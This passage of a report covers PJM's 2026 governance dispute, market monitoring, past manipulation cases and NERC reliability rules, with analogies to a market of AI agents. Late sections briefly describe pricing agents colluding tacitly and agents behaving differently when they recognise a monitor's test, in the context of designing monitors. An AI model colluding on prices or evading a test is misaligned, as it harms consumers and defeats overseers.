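The states wanted a way to put their own proposals before FERC. Indiana asked for this right on resource adequacy and on how to divide the cost of new lines, according to Latitude Media. The PJM Governors' Collaborative suggested a "jump ball", in which FERC would receive both proposals and choose between them if state regulators disagreed with PJM on a major issue. The Organization of PJM States (OPSI, 2026), which represents the state utility commissions, also wanted a way to bring issues into PJM's process over members' objections.

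PJM surveyed its members soon after the conference. Only 52 companies responded, and they agreed on little beyond a few subjects, such as longer terms for directors. Many answered "maybe", which PJM took as a sign that members were open to negotiation, though some may have preferred not to commit themselves in public.

On August 10 FERC ordered mediation, to begin on September 1, and told PJM to draft reforms for the parties to discuss.

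### What PJM's management proposed

PJM's *FERC Mediation Term Sheet* (2026) sets out eight reforms that management presented to members on August 19. The most important would move the rules for the energy market and transmission planning out of the Operating Agreement, which the members control, and leave them only in the tariff. PJM could then propose changes to FERC without the members' approval and get an answer within 60 days.

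Member votes on PJM's main functions would become advisory. Management could put forward its own proposal at every stage, even if another had more support, and the chief executive could start a faster process for urgent matters. Management also wanted to abolish one of the two senior committees because it duplicated the other's work. Directors would serve a single nine-year term, and the board would consider voting on major decisions in open session, where each director could first explain their position.

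The remaining reforms concerned the states. They would get seats on the committee that nominates directors, and governors' representatives would join OPSI alongside the utility regulators. OPSI could bring proposals on resource adequacy into PJM's process at any stage. It could also have PJM send such a proposal to FERC, but only if it met several conditions:

- PJM's stakeholder process had already agreed to take up the subject.
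- The states had signed a memorandum on which responsibilities were theirs and which were PJM's.
- A supermajority of OPSI supported the proposal.
- A majority of PJM's Members Committee, its top committee, voted for it.

Even then, the board could refuse if it thought the proposal would endanger reliability. So management's first plan would have let the members block the states too.

Management's plan was also weak on board independence. At present, nobody can join the board within two years of being an employee or director of a PJM member. FERC had asked whether to shorten this to one year, and PJM replied that it would rather abolish the waiting period to attract more candidates. PJM would still have rules against financial conflicts, but it was asking for a more powerful board that members could not easily remove, while making it easier for people to join that board straight from the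 industry.

### Three plans and one vote

After a month of confidential talks, members considered three plans on September 30, one each from management, state consumer advocates, and a group of members. Management had revised its plan a week earlier. The table compares management's plan and the member group's plan with the current rules, drawing on Power Play NJ and on PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Membership Elects Janet Dietrich to Board of Managers* (2026).

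| | Today | Management's plan | Members' plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on the nominating committee | Five for members, two for directors | Adds two for states and one for an independent appointee | Adds one for states |
| Directors' terms | Three years, renewable | Nine years in the August version, four years and renewable in September's | Four years, renewable |
| States' proposals on resource adequacy | States cannot file them | Go to FERC beside PJM's own if most state regulators agree, covering at least eight states and 66% of demand | As in management's plan, but two-thirds of members must also agree |
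| Members' votes | Binding on some subjects | Advisory in the August version | Binding, with sector weighting in lower committees too |

Members now have five of the seven votes on the nominating committee. Their plan would add one seat, while management's would add three. If the existing seats stayed the same and every new seat carried a vote, members would keep a majority under their own plan, with five of eight votes. Under management's plan they would have five of ten, and could not choose a candidate without support from someone else on the committee.

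Management had moved towards the states' position during the talks. Its September plan dropped the member vote on state proposals, though the board could still hold back a proposal on reliability grounds, subject to FERC's review. The consumer advocates went further and wanted no veto over state proposals. All three September plans set four-year terms for directors.

The members approved only their own plan. Power Play NJ says a coalition of for-profit companies wrote it, and Consumers for a Better Grid says nearly all the consumer advocates opposed it. Altenburg counts 15 advocates among the 37 voters in the end-use customer sector, which gives them about 8% of the total vote. But at least some distributors or end-use customers must have supported the plan, because the other three sectors (generation owners, transmission owners and other suppliers) fall short of the threshold even when they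 are unanimous.

PJM reported the result to FERC the same day and said that OPSI, the Governors' Collaborative and other state representatives were not satisfied with the plan. In a letter to the board, quoted by Altenburg, state officials objected that the plan would give members new filing rights over resource adequacy and control of a new steering committee. Danielle Friel Otten, a Pennsylvania state representative, said that members had responded to a call for a more independent PJM by "voting themselves veto power over the very decisions at issue".

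### The case for the members

Some members accepted much of the criticism. ODEC (2026), a power supplier that belongs to local electricity cooperatives, proposed public board meetings, a place for states on the nominating committee, and an end to extra votes for members' affiliates in lower committees. It also wanted the board to treat affordability as part of its duty to the public. But it wanted to keep the committees and opposed giving states formal votes or their own filing rights. It thought states could make their position known through advisory votes.

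Members have decent reasons to want more than an advisory role. They know how the rules work in practice, and PJM's management agrees that their expertise and range of views are worth preserving. They also invest in plants and lines that last for decades, and a board that can change the rules on its own could make those investments worth much less. If members could only advise, and directors served nine years without facing re-election, the main check on an expensive mistake would be FERC, which has to accept any reasonable proposal from PJM.

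States are not neutral either. A governor may want lower prices before an election, or rules that favour plants in the governor's own state.

An article in Utility Dive opposes state filing rights on legal grounds, citing an old case in which Massachusetts made a utility file a proposal with FERC. FERC rejected the filing because section 205 covers changes that the utility itself wants, and a federal appeals court agreed. The article argues that FERC should reject state proposals even if PJM agrees to share its rights. This seems too strong as a general rule, since Blumsack points to MISO and SPP as workable models for sharing filing rights with states.

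These arguments justify some check on the board, and perhaps some caution about the states. They are much weaker reasons for the two-thirds vote on state proposals about resource adequacy. The board can already make its own proposals on that subject without the members' consent, so the members' plan would subject the states to a veto that the board does not face.

### Why PJM can't easily reform itself

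Since the members control the Operating Agreement, management was asking them to vote away their own veto. PJM said that even the states' seats on the nominating committee probably needed the members' approval. Members might vote to give up power if they think the alternative is worse, and FERC's threat was supposed to persuade them that it was.

PJM had already tried once to bypass its members. After they refused in May 2024 to move the transmission planning rules into the tariff, PJM and the transmission owners took the matter to FERC without them. Their negotiated package also changed the agreement between PJM and the owners, and they told FERC that the parts of the package could not be separated. FERC rejected it in December 2024. It found that eight of the changes to the owners' agreement were not just and reasonable, and that PJM had not proved the existing arrangement unjust and unreasonable.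 The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rejection in June 2026, explaining that the problem with the eight changes was enough to reject the whole package (Dreid (2026), in *DC Circ. Backs FERC Rejection Of Grid-Planning Deal*).

PJM spent two years trying to make a single change and failed. R Street, a think tank, says state regulators had supported the basic idea and blames the failure on unnecessary additions to the deal. But once PJM had lost its members' support, it needed the support of the transmission owners, who had their own interests.

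The board could do some things without anyone's permission. R Street notes that the board could share its filing rights over resource adequacy with the states. But in August, PJM offered to do this only if a majority of members approved each state proposal. It dropped that condition in September.

Founders of an operator for AI agents could avoid some of this trouble by deciding at the start who may change the voting rules. If the 40 hauliers at the port give themselves a veto over changes to their own votes, they will probably find the veto hard to give up ten years later, when some have built their businesses around it.

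### Threats to leave

Some of PJM's participants can also threaten to leave. By July 2026, American Electric Power (AEP), one of its transmission owners, was considering leaving (Howland, 2026, *FERC will impose reforms if PJM fails to adopt changes by September*). AEP was among the Midwestern utilities whose entry in 2004 produced the savings that Mansur and White measured. If it left, customers might lose some of those savings, depending on how AEP traded with PJM afterwards.

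States have made similar threats. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, threatened in January 2025 to pull the state out of PJM over high prices. The previous year he had led several governors in a complaint to FERC about the capacity market, according to Energy Central. PJM's board asked FERC for a price cap five weeks after the threat. The board had other reasons to worry about prices, but the timing suggests that the pressure helped persuade it.

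These threats make a compromise harder to reach. Transmission owners may consider leaving if a reform costs them too much, and a governor may consider pulling their state out if nothing changes. FERC has to take both possibilities seriously because it never made membership in a grid operator mandatory.

### What FERC can impose

A week before the deadline, Ari Peskoe, director of the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard Law School, argued in *FERC has options for modernizing PJM's governance* (2026) that FERC has the authority to change who holds filing rights at PJM and to alter the nominating committee. Peskoe considers filing rights the central issue. If Peskoe is right, FERC could impose two of the most important parts of management's plan without the members' consent.

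This power has limits. The 2004 ruling about California's grid operator stops FERC from replacing a board. Changing the committee that nominates directors is a smaller step, but members who dislike the change could ask a court to decide whether the ruling forbids that too. FERC also has less power over the transmission owners. In *Atlantic City Electric v. FERC*, a 2002 case about PJM, a federal appeals court ruled that FERC could not force them to give up their own filing rights.

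FERC would also have to show under section 206 that PJM's current rules are unjust and unreasonable. In 2024, FERC found that PJM had failed to show this about the planning rules, so FERC would need to explain why it had reached a different conclusion. The conference and the failed negotiations probably give FERC better evidence than PJM had then.

Without waiting for FERC, the governors of all 13 PJM states and the mayor of Washington, D.C., signed an agreement on October 8 that formally established the Governors' Collaborative (Knapp, 2026, *Governors unite to demand accountability from power grid operator PJM*). The next day, FERC blocked most of a separate PJM plan to make data centres responsible for their costs, according to Consumers for a Better Grid. FERC, as well as PJM's members, was therefore an obstacle to change.

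By November 2, more than a month after the deadline, FERC had not imposed any governance reforms. Consumers for a Better Grid was urging FERC to reject the members' plan and require formal roles for the states. PJM was preparing for another capacity auction under its existing rules.

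## Who watches the market and the operator?

In November 2026, a few weeks before PJM's next capacity auction, PJM's market monitor publicly opposed holding it. The monitor and state ratepayer advocates wanted PJM to take data centres out of its demand forecast first. They warned that a December auction would threaten reliability and could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM had hired the monitor but could not stop it from speaking out, largely because of a dispute between the monitor and PJM's management in 2007.

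### What a market monitor does

FERC requires each grid operator it regulates to have a market monitor, a unit or firm that watches the market for manipulation, market power and faulty rules. A seller has market power if it can move the price by withholding supply or raising its offer.

A monitor can detect when a company withholds power to raise prices because it sees the confidential offers that plant owners send the operator, along with information about their plants' costs and breakdowns. Suppose a company owns three plants and reports that one has broken down on the hottest afternoon of the year. The shortage raises the price, and the other two plants earn more than all three would have. Rivals see only the high price, but the monitor can check whether the company's plants often break down on hot afternoons and can ask for the repair records.

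Under its current contract, which PJM (2024) filed with FERC, the monitor has four core functions. It evaluates market rules and recommends changes, reports on how well the markets perform, looks for participants that manipulate prices or evade the rules, and checks how PJM itself applies the rules and runs the markets. The last function guards against a biased or careless operator. If an operator declared that a 60 MW line could carry only 30 MW, a monitor with access to the operator's data could ask why.

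The monitor's main power is to report what it finds. It can refer a suspect to FERC, which can investigate and impose penalties. It can also propose new rules, or tell FERC, the states and PJM's members that it thinks PJM is applying a rule wrongly, but it cannot order PJM to do anything differently. Its annual report must go to FERC, state regulators, and PJM's board, managers and members at the same time, according to the *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, the company that monitors PJM. PJM's managers therefore can't soften the report before others read it.

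A monitor's advice can take years to have an effect. James and colleagues found that monitors in every region had repeated some recommendations year after year. In 2015, 14 of the 22 recommendations from the Midwestern operator's monitor were repeats. They don't think this proves the process is broken, because many changes need new software and long negotiations, and most of the old recommendations they looked at eventually led to something. But a company that profits from a faulty rule can keep doing so in the meantime.

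### The three-pivotal-supplier test

Investigations are slow too, so grid operators also cap some offers automatically. PJM decides which ones with the three-pivotal-supplier test. A supplier is pivotal if buyers cannot get all the power they need without it. PJM asks whether a supplier would be pivotal together with the two largest other suppliers:

Score = (total supply − the two largest other suppliers − the supplier being tested) ÷ demand

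A supplier with a score of 1 or less fails. Suppose a congested line leaves five companies able to serve an area that needs 40 MW, and together they can supply 160 MW.

| Supplier | Can supply | Left without it and the two largest others | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 MW | 40 MW | 1.00 | Fails |
| B | 40 MW | 40 MW | 1.00 | Fails |
| C | 30 MW | 40 MW | 1.00 | Fails |
| D | 20 MW | 50 MW | 1.25 | Passes |
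| E | 20 MW | 50 MW | 1.25 | Passes |

The three largest suppliers always get the same score, because each calculation removes the same three companies. D and E could meet demand without them only by selling everything they have, so neither would have much reason to keep its price down. If demand fell to 39 MW, all five would pass.

This test is strict. Suppliers have 160 MW available to meet 40 MW of demand, and no company is pivotal alone, since 110 MW would remain even without A. The test guards against a few large sellers raising their prices together, and it requires no evidence that they have talked to one another.

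Failing the test is not an offence, but PJM can hold a supplier that fails to an offer based on its costs. This makes little difference to a company that was already offering at cost. What the costs are and who should judge them are more open to dispute. In 2008 FERC decided that PJM's monitor had too much discretion over offers in the capacity market, and approved a plan under which sellers that failed the market power screen could submit their cost data to PJM (Electricity Forum's *FERC approves plan to limit MMU's authority*). In the energy market, the monitor wants PJM to run every plant that fails the test on its cost-based offer, according to a summary by GridBeyond, an energy technology company.

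Some operators, including New York's, look at behaviour as well as market structure. They compare a plant's offer with a reference level based on its costs or past offers, and cap the offer if it is far above that level and would noticeably raise the price. This doesn't affect honest sellers. But where the reference level depends on past offers, a patient seller can raise it by gradually increasing its offers.

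### California, JPMorgan and GreenHat

Market monitoring has failed expensively in at least three well-known cases, for different reasons. The largest was in California, where a new power market opened in 1998. Wholesale power there cost $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000, up from $2.04 billion the summer before. The economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak attributed 59% of the increase, or about $4.1 billion, to market power. The rest came from higher production costs and from profits that cheaper plants would have earned even in a competitive market.

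Some traders also used outright tricks. Enron, an energy trading company, scheduled power in a loop and collected payments for relieving congestion that it had not relieved. Others exploited the price cap, which was $250 per MWh for part of 2000 but did not apply to emergency purchases from other states. A trader could buy power in California, export it on paper, and sell it back above the cap. California's largest utility went bankrupt in April 2001, and the state had rolling blackouts.

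California's grid operator had monitors who warned about market power. They had most of the data they needed, although they could not easily track power once it left the state. The market's rules were a much bigger problem, because they made utilities buy most of their power at short notice, when sellers had the most leverage, and set a price cap with a loophole. FERC also lacked authority, because no general law banned manipulation of power markets, and it was slow to use the authority it had. It did not impose price limits across the West until June 2001. In 2005, Congress banned manipulation and let FERC impose penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

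FERC used this power against JPMorgan, whose traders controlled some old, inefficient gas plants in California. The plants usually cost more to run than their electricity was worth. But California's grid operator guaranteed that a plant it selected would recover its costs, and let the owner register some of those costs at up to twice their actual level. In a simplified example, a plant cost $40 per MWh to run when the market price was $30. JPMorgan could get the plant selected by offering some of its electricity at a price below zero, and then collect up to $80 per MWh.

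The operator's internal monitor noticed the pattern and referred JPMorgan to FERC. The operator closed the loophole, but the traders found others. FERC's investigators counted 12 manipulative strategies in California and the Midwest between 2010 and 2012. In July 2013 JPMorgan settled for $410 million, made up of a $285 million penalty and $125 million in repaid profits, without admitting or denying a violation. The monitor had the data and FERC had the authority, but the rules were faulty, and each repair took long enough for the traders to find the next gap. A trading agent could probably find such gaps faster, since it can test small variations in its offers all day.

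In the third case, PJM had the data, but its rules did not require it to act. GreenHat Energy was a small company that traded financial transmission rights. These pay their holder when congestion makes power more expensive in one place than in another, and cost the holder money when the price difference is reversed. PJM based its collateral requirements mainly on past congestion, so a right that would have paid well in earlier years needed almost no collateral, even if a new line was about to remove the congestion.

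GreenHat built up the largest portfolio in PJM, 890 million MWh, with about $600,000 of collateral. When PJM became worried and asked for more collateral, it accepted a pledge of money that GreenHat said another company would owe GreenHat. GreenHat defaulted in June 2018, and PJM's other members had to cover losses of about $179 million. In 2021 FERC ordered GreenHat and two of its owners to pay $242 million in penalties and forfeited profits, but by then the company had little money left.

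PJM could see every position GreenHat held, but it lacked a sensible collateral rule and, apparently, staff who knew enough about trading to be alarmed earlier. PJM later set a minimum of 10 cents of collateral per MWh, which would have required about $89 million for GreenHat's portfolio.

### Who hires the monitor, and who can dismiss it

A monitor with good data may still keep quiet if it depends on the people it monitors. FERC's Order 719 emphasised that monitors must be independent, but it let each operator choose an internal monitor, an external one or both, as James and colleagues explain. California's operator and SPP have internal units. The board of New York's operator retains an outside firm, whose duties include reporting rule violations, design flaws and abuses of market power to FERC (NYISO, *Market Monitoring Unit*, 2021). New England's operator has both.

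| | Typical internal unit | PJM's external firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires it | The grid operator | PJM's board, under a contract filed with FERC |
| Who pays | The grid operator, out of its general charges to grid users | Grid users, through a separate charge that PJM collects |
| Who can dismiss it | The grid operator, normally through its board | PJM's board can propose it, but FERC has to agree |

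An internal unit is close to the control room and can ask an engineer about a strange price the same morning, but its staff work for the organisation whose mistakes they are supposed to report. An external firm has more distance, though it presumably wants its client to renew its contract. How a monitor can be dismissed may therefore matter more than whether it is internal or external. California's internal unit caught JPMorgan, so an internal monitor can do good work, at least when it is investigating a trader rather than its own employer.

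### The 2007 dispute at PJM

PJM's monitor was originally an internal unit, headed by the economist Joseph Bowring. According to Giberson's *PJM Market Monitor Reports Interference from Management*, PJM was then the only regional power market in the United States without an external monitor or official outside adviser. The unit reported to both the board and management. Under the rules FERC described in a 2006 case, it needed the board's approval to file complaints, reports or tariff changes.

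At a FERC conference in April 2007, Bowring said of the monitoring unit that "we have not been permitted to be independent" (Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Pulling An Inside Job*). Bowring added in a written statement that PJM's managers saw the monitor first as an employee, who had to obey orders like any other.

Two groups complained to FERC within three weeks. One consisted mainly of consumer advocates, electricity cooperatives, towns and industrial customers, and the other of state utility regulators. Both alleged that PJM had interfered with the monitor's work. The consumers' group asked FERC to restore the monitor's staff to 2006 levels and guarantee its access to data. The regulators proposed that FERC, as a last resort, revoke PJM's status as a regional transmission organisation.

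After FERC reviewed more than 2,700 pages of documents, its *Order on Offer of Settlement and Complaints* (2007) found that PJM had not violated its tariff, but that management had supervised the monitor to an "unusual degree" and that the tension between them could compromise the monitor's work. One reason FERC found no violation was that Bowring would not allege one. In January 2007 he had told a FERC employee by email that one of PJM's actions violated the tariff, but he then declined to make a formal referral. He later told FERC only that PJM's conduct might become a violation if left unchecked.

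This is weak evidence that PJM had behaved properly, since Bowring was still its employee. State regulators argued that FERC had deferred too much to Bowring's opinion and should have let them investigate for themselves. FERC refused to reopen the question, partly because a settlement had already given the complainants the remedies they wanted.

PJM had offered in August 2007 to move the monitor into a separate company with a two-year contract. The complainants rejected this, and a senior FERC official helped the parties negotiate better terms. FERC's *Order Approving Uncontested Settlement and Denying Rehearing* (2008) sets them out:

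- Bowring would form a company, Monitoring Analytics, with a contract for six years and a first annual budget of about $9.3 million.
- Nobody could preview, edit or delay the monitor's findings.
- PJM's board could end the contract only after FERC had found this justified, FERC had approved a process for choosing a successor, and that process had produced one.

The settlement also gave the monitor direct access to PJM's data and let FERC resolve disputes over the monitor's budget (ElectricNet, *Settlement Resolves Future Structure, Independence Of PJM Market Monitoring Unit*, 2008). The monitoring company began work in August 2008.

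### The argument over the monitor's contract

The monitor was still vulnerable when its contract came up for renewal. In March 2023, about halfway through a contract that ran to the end of 2025, PJM's board asked for comments on terms such as the budget and the ownership of intellectual property. Mills (2023), a board member, published the replies with a summary, and they covered much more than those terms.

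Some commenters wanted PJM to open the contract to competitive bids, which would at least have shown whether it was paying a fair price. Some thought the monitor had become an advocate for consumers, who already have their own advocates. Others complained that the monitor was both "rule-maker and enforcer", because it designs market rules and then judges how the market performs. They have a point, since a monitor might be slow to admit that a rule it designed works badly. But the monitor often knows more about a faulty rule than anyone except the companies that profit from it. If it could only comment on other people's proposals, those companies could help keep the rule in place by not proposing changes.

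Replacing the monitor would also have been difficult, because Monitoring Analytics owned much of the software and analysis that its work depends on. Commenters worried that no other firm could take over without these. State regulators agreed this was a problem, but said PJM would have to pay the full value of anything it took. They were more concerned about the timing of the review, which could pressure the monitor to accept changes in the hope of being rehired. According to Mills's summary, many commenters thought the review felt "menacing" to the monitor.

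The board agreed that some comments had gone beyond what it had asked for (PJM (2023)). Negotiations continued until December 2024 and needed help from a FERC mediator. They produced another six-year contract, nearly identical to the old one, that runs from January 2026 to the end of 2031. The only substantive change is a list of 13 qualifications for the person who heads the monitor, which will matter when Bowring retires. PJM's board reviews the monitor's performance at least once a year and can criticise its priorities, but cannot set them. If the relationship ends, PJM can keep using the monitor's recent intellectual property at a fair market price.

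The two organisations are still not fully separate. PJM lends the monitor money, at interest, for equipment and working capital, and may run background checks on the monitor's staff. The contract also lets the monitor recommend market designs, so the complaint about rule-making could easily return before 2031. But the monitor's public objection to the December 2026 auction is fairly good evidence that the new contract has not made it timid.

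### What a monitor of AI agents would need

A monitor for the port's booking system, or for a market where AI agents buy and sell, would need records of more than bids and bookings. In the Microsoft experiments, the seller whose offer arrived first usually won, so the monitor would need to know when the operator received and delivered each message and how it ranked the results. The operator would have to keep these logs in a form that it could not alter without detection, because the monitor would use them to check the operator too.

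In 2026, such logs exist mostly within single companies, in places such as agentgateway software or a marketplace's own servers. This leaves the gap that Reid and colleagues describe in monitoring across companies.

The monitor would also have to know who owns each agent. Signed agent cards provide some of this information, but a company can operate through several subsidiaries, and people can move between companies. Two of GreenHat's owners had previously traded power at JPMorgan, which would have been a good reason to watch GreenHat closely. Besides the owner, the monitor would need to know each agent's software vendor and underlying model. No institution is clearly responsible even for linking vendors' identity systems, so a register with all this information is unlikely to exist soon.

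The vendor's name matters because agents can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages, as the pricing simulations suggest. A monitor that looked only for suspicious conversations would miss this. The three-pivotal-supplier test looks at market structure instead, so it would work on agents with little change. Suppose suppliers D and E in the earlier example, with 20 MW each, both let the same vendor's agent set their prices. Separately, each scores 1.25 and passes. If the monitor counts them as one supplier of 40 MW, removing that supplier along with A and B leaves only 30 MW to meet 40 MW of demand, so the score falls to 0.75 and both fail.

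Two companies that use the same software won't necessarily behave as one, so the monitor might treat the second result as a reason to investigate further rather than as grounds for a price cap. It could then test the software directly, for example by putting copies of the agents in a simulated market, having one seller cut its price, and seeing whether the others punish the cut and then return to the old price. A monitor can hardly do this with human traders. However, the agents might behave differently if they recognised the test, and vendors would have to hand over working copies. Researchers already run similar experiments, and the pivotal-supplier test is used daily in electricity markets, but the two would have to be combined to make a routine test for collusion between commercial agents.

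Of the requirements, confidentiality is the one the electricity industry has the most complete model for. If competitors could read the logs, their agents might find it easier to collude. PJM's *Attachment M* (2022), the rulebook for its monitor, bars members from seeing one another's confidential data but lets them see combined figures that don't reveal any one company's data. FERC can obtain whatever it asks for. State regulators must first certify to FERC that they can protect the data. When a state regulator asks for a company's data, the monitor tells the company within two business days and normally supplies the data within five, which gives the company a short time to object. A regulator that leaks the data can lose its access.

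The port could copy most of these rules into its contracts with the hauliers. It would have more trouble replacing FERC, which protects PJM's monitor from dismissal and receives its referrals. A competition authority could take up a case of collusion, and a court could hear a claim of fraud. But if the port's monitor found that the operator had been delivering one firm's messages first, and no law or contract forbade it, the monitor might be able to do little more than publish its findings.

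## What makes reliability rules binding?

PJM's market monitor can report a company but cannot punish it. A US power company that breaks a reliability rule, however, can be fined more than $1 million a day. These rules exist to prevent blackouts. For nearly forty years the industry wrote its own, and nobody could enforce them. Congress made them binding only after a blackout in 2003 cut power to about 50 million people.

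### Four decades of voluntary rules

Utilities connected their grids so they could help one another when a plant failed, but the connections also let failures spread. In 1965, a blackout in the Northeast lasted about 13 hours. Two years later, Congress considered a bill to let FERC's predecessor oversee reliability. *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era*, by Macey, Welton and Wiseman, recounts that utilities opposed the bill, arguing that an industry as varied as theirs could critique itself with better knowledge than a federal agency could. Instead of federal oversight, twelve regional groups of utilities founded what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in June 1968.

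NERC published criteria for running the grid safely, but a utility that ignored them risked only its neighbours' disapproval. This worked fairly well among monopolies. A monopoly utility could charge its customers for a spare line and earn a profit on it. It also had good reason to watch its neighbours, because their mistakes could black out its own customers. An independent power plant that had to compete on price could not pass on its costs so easily.

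In 1996 the loss of a power line in Idaho led to a blackout that affected two million people in fourteen states, Canada and Mexico. A federal task force called the system of voluntary rules "clearly unsustainable" in competitive markets. NERC largely agreed. It wanted binding rules that the industry would still write, under the supervision of a government agency. By 1999 it had draft legislation with support from utilities, large industrial customers and Enron. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) reports that several bills in Congress included the draft, but none passed. One of the most contentious questions was how to divide authority between the states and the federal government.

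On August 14, 2003, a power line in Ohio disconnected itself after touching a tree that the utility FirstEnergy had failed to trim. Its power shifted to other lines, which overloaded and disconnected too. FirstEnergy's staff did not react in time because an alarm had failed and they lacked training. AEP, a neighboring utility, also managed its lines badly. The blackout spread across eight states and parts of Canada, cost between $4.5 billion and $10 billion, and led to nearly 100 deaths in New York City alone.

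Investigators found that companies had violated NERC's rules, and that NERC lacked both the power to enforce them and structural independence from the industry. Congress then put NERC's draft into the Energy Policy Act of 2005 almost word for word. Some people doubted that such a consensus-minded organisation could enforce anything. Its president, Richard Sergel, replied, "If you want us to be a dictator, we can be a dictator." FERC gave NERC the job of enforcing the rules in July 2006.

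The blackout prompted Congress to act when it did, but the law's content came from a draft the industry had finished years earlier. If a serious accident involving AI agents ever led to legislation, whoever had a workable draft ready would probably have a similar advantage in shaping it.

### How a draft becomes an enforceable rule

Any NERC member can request a new standard. A committee with two representatives from each of ten industry segments oversees the drafting, and then NERC's members vote. As at PJM, the result depends on the share of yes votes in each segment, and a proposal needs two-thirds of the weighted total.

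According to Macey and colleagues, transmission owners had 125 voters in their segment in 2023, generators had 117 and utilities that supply customers had 105. Large customers had five, and small customers and government bodies had three each. Segments normally have equal weight, but a segment with fewer than ten voters has less, so customers and governments have little influence. A large utility that owns plants and lines and also supplies customers can vote in several segments.

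In July 2026, members approved a revised standard on keeping solar, wind and battery plants connected during brief disturbances. It won 88% of the weighted vote, although the New York State Reliability Council voted against it (NYSRC, *NERC Standards Balloting Summary*, 2026).

A standard that passes goes to NERC's board, which can adopt or reject it but not edit it. The 2005 Act requires the board to be independent, though many board members used to run utilities and a committee of industry representatives elects them. An agenda from NERC (2026) put standards on physical security and on monitoring companies' internal computer networks before the board for adoption.

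FERC then approves the standard or sends it back. It cannot write or amend one, and the Act requires it to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. But it can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem by a deadline. FERC has used this power far more than its power to refuse. By early 2025 it had sent back only three proposed standards, whereas between 2007 and March 2016 it issued 819 instructions to NERC about standards. In 2007 it approved 83 of NERC's first 107 standards, which made them binding, while ordering changes to 56 of them.

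For a few years, NERC's members could block these orders by voting down the standards FERC had asked for. FERC objected in 2010, when a standard took almost 22 months on average to develop, and made NERC change its rules. If the members fail to produce what FERC ordered, NERC's board can now hold a technical conference and a new vote that needs only 60% approval, or have NERC's management prepare a draft. The board first used these procedures in 2024, after members had repeatedly rejected an earlier version of the rule for solar and wind plants. It held a conference, the drafters revised the text, and the members passed it. PJM's board has no comparable way to bypass its members on the rules they control.

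NERC's process for writing standards is still slow. A task force argued in NERC's *MSPPTF White Paper* (2025) that the process needed "transformational change". In February 2026, NERC's board accepted the task force's recommendations, including simpler ballots and a faster route for urgent projects (MRO's *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (2026)). In July 2026, FERC (2026) gave NERC another urgent project, ordering it to write standards for "computational loads", such as large data centres. NERC has until December 31 to propose which owners of these loads must register, and until March 1, 2027 to submit a plan for further standards.

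Six regional organisations enforce the standards for NERC. They audit companies, make spot checks and collect companies' reports of their own violations. By 2025 they covered more than 1,800 companies. They can also impose fines. NERC must send each fine to FERC, which has 30 days to decide whether to review it. FERC can also enforce a standard itself.

The maximum fine is $1,584,648 per violation per day, an amount FERC set in January 2025 (Federal Register). Agencies normally raise such limits every year, but inflation data for October 2025 were missing, and White House budget office guidance left the 2025 amounts in place, according to another agency's notice (Federal Register, 2026). As of early 2025, NERC's own guidelines listed a maximum of $1,291,894. Nearly all cases end in settlements. The utility Florida Power & Light, for example, paid $25 million to settle a case over a 2008 blackout.

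FERC has insisted on seeing even minor violations. In 2017 it refused to let NERC stop publishing minor violations that companies had logged themselves, and in 2022 it refused to drop the minimum audit frequency for the most important operators.

Binding rules seem to have worked well against the causes of the 2003 blackout, though First and Faugust concede that the lack of a repeat could be "sheer luck". Utilities now have to keep trees away from their power lines. Trees still hit lines, but none has set off a cascading blackout in the two decades since. The worst case, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers.

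### Orders that take effect within minutes

Fines and audits don't help once a grid has started to collapse. Supply and demand have to match at every moment. The generators turn in step, producing current that alternates at 60 cycles a second (60 hertz). If demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too far, power plants disconnect to protect their equipment, which makes the shortage worse.

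Control rooms therefore have emergency powers that need no vote or prior approval. The highest authority in each area is the reliability coordinator, a role that regional grid operators often fill. It can order a power plant to produce more or a local utility to cut off customers. The company must obey unless doing so would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible, or would damage equipment. Utilities usually rotate the cuts among neighbourhoods and try to spare hospitals. If the grid's frequency keeps falling despite these cuts, switches disconnect customers automatically.

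The US Energy Secretary has a separate, slower power to order plants to run in an emergency, which the government used in 2025 to keep ageing plants open.

In an emergency, companies have to obey orders and can complain afterwards. They would be much less willing to accept this if the person giving the orders worked for a competitor. An order that shuts one plant and starts another moves money between their owners, and nobody can check the reasons at the time. Independence therefore matters even more for emergency powers than for routine decisions.

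### Texas, February 2021

A winter storm in February 2021 tested the rules and the emergency powers in Texas. FERC does not regulate the state's power market, but NERC's standards apply there. As plants froze, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, the whole grid would have shut down, and restarting it could have taken weeks. The operators prevented this by ordering the largest controlled power cuts in US history.

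The power cuts were still a catastrophe. About 10 million people in Texas lost electricity, and nearly half of Texans lost running water. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, most of them caused by the loss of power. Some people died of hypothermia or of carbon monoxide poisoning from improvised heating, and others died when their medical equipment lost power. Estimates of the economic damage range from $80 billion to $130 billion.

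Equipment disabled directly by the cold accounted for 53% of the lost generation. Gas plants were the largest part of the problem, and some also ran short of fuel. Wells and pipelines needed electricity to keep gas moving, so cutting their power reduced the fuel supply further. Texas could import little power because it had deliberately kept its grid mostly separate from its neighbours' grids.

The industry had known about the danger for a decade. After a cold spell caused outages in 2011, NERC advised companies to protect their plants and started work on a binding standard. It dropped the project after a committee decided in 2013 that extreme weather was a low priority and the voluntary guidelines were adequate. First and Faugust, who generally defend NERC, call that decision perhaps "one of the most regrettable missteps" in its record. By 2019, after two more damaging cold spells, a third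 of the plant owners and operators in one survey still had no winter protection measures.

Texas had no binding cold-weather rule when the February 2021 storm hit. Macey and colleagues say NERC started writing one only after that storm, while First and Faugust say it started after the 2018 cold spell. First and Faugust are probably right, because NERC filed its first cold-weather standards in June 2021, and four months would have been remarkably quick.

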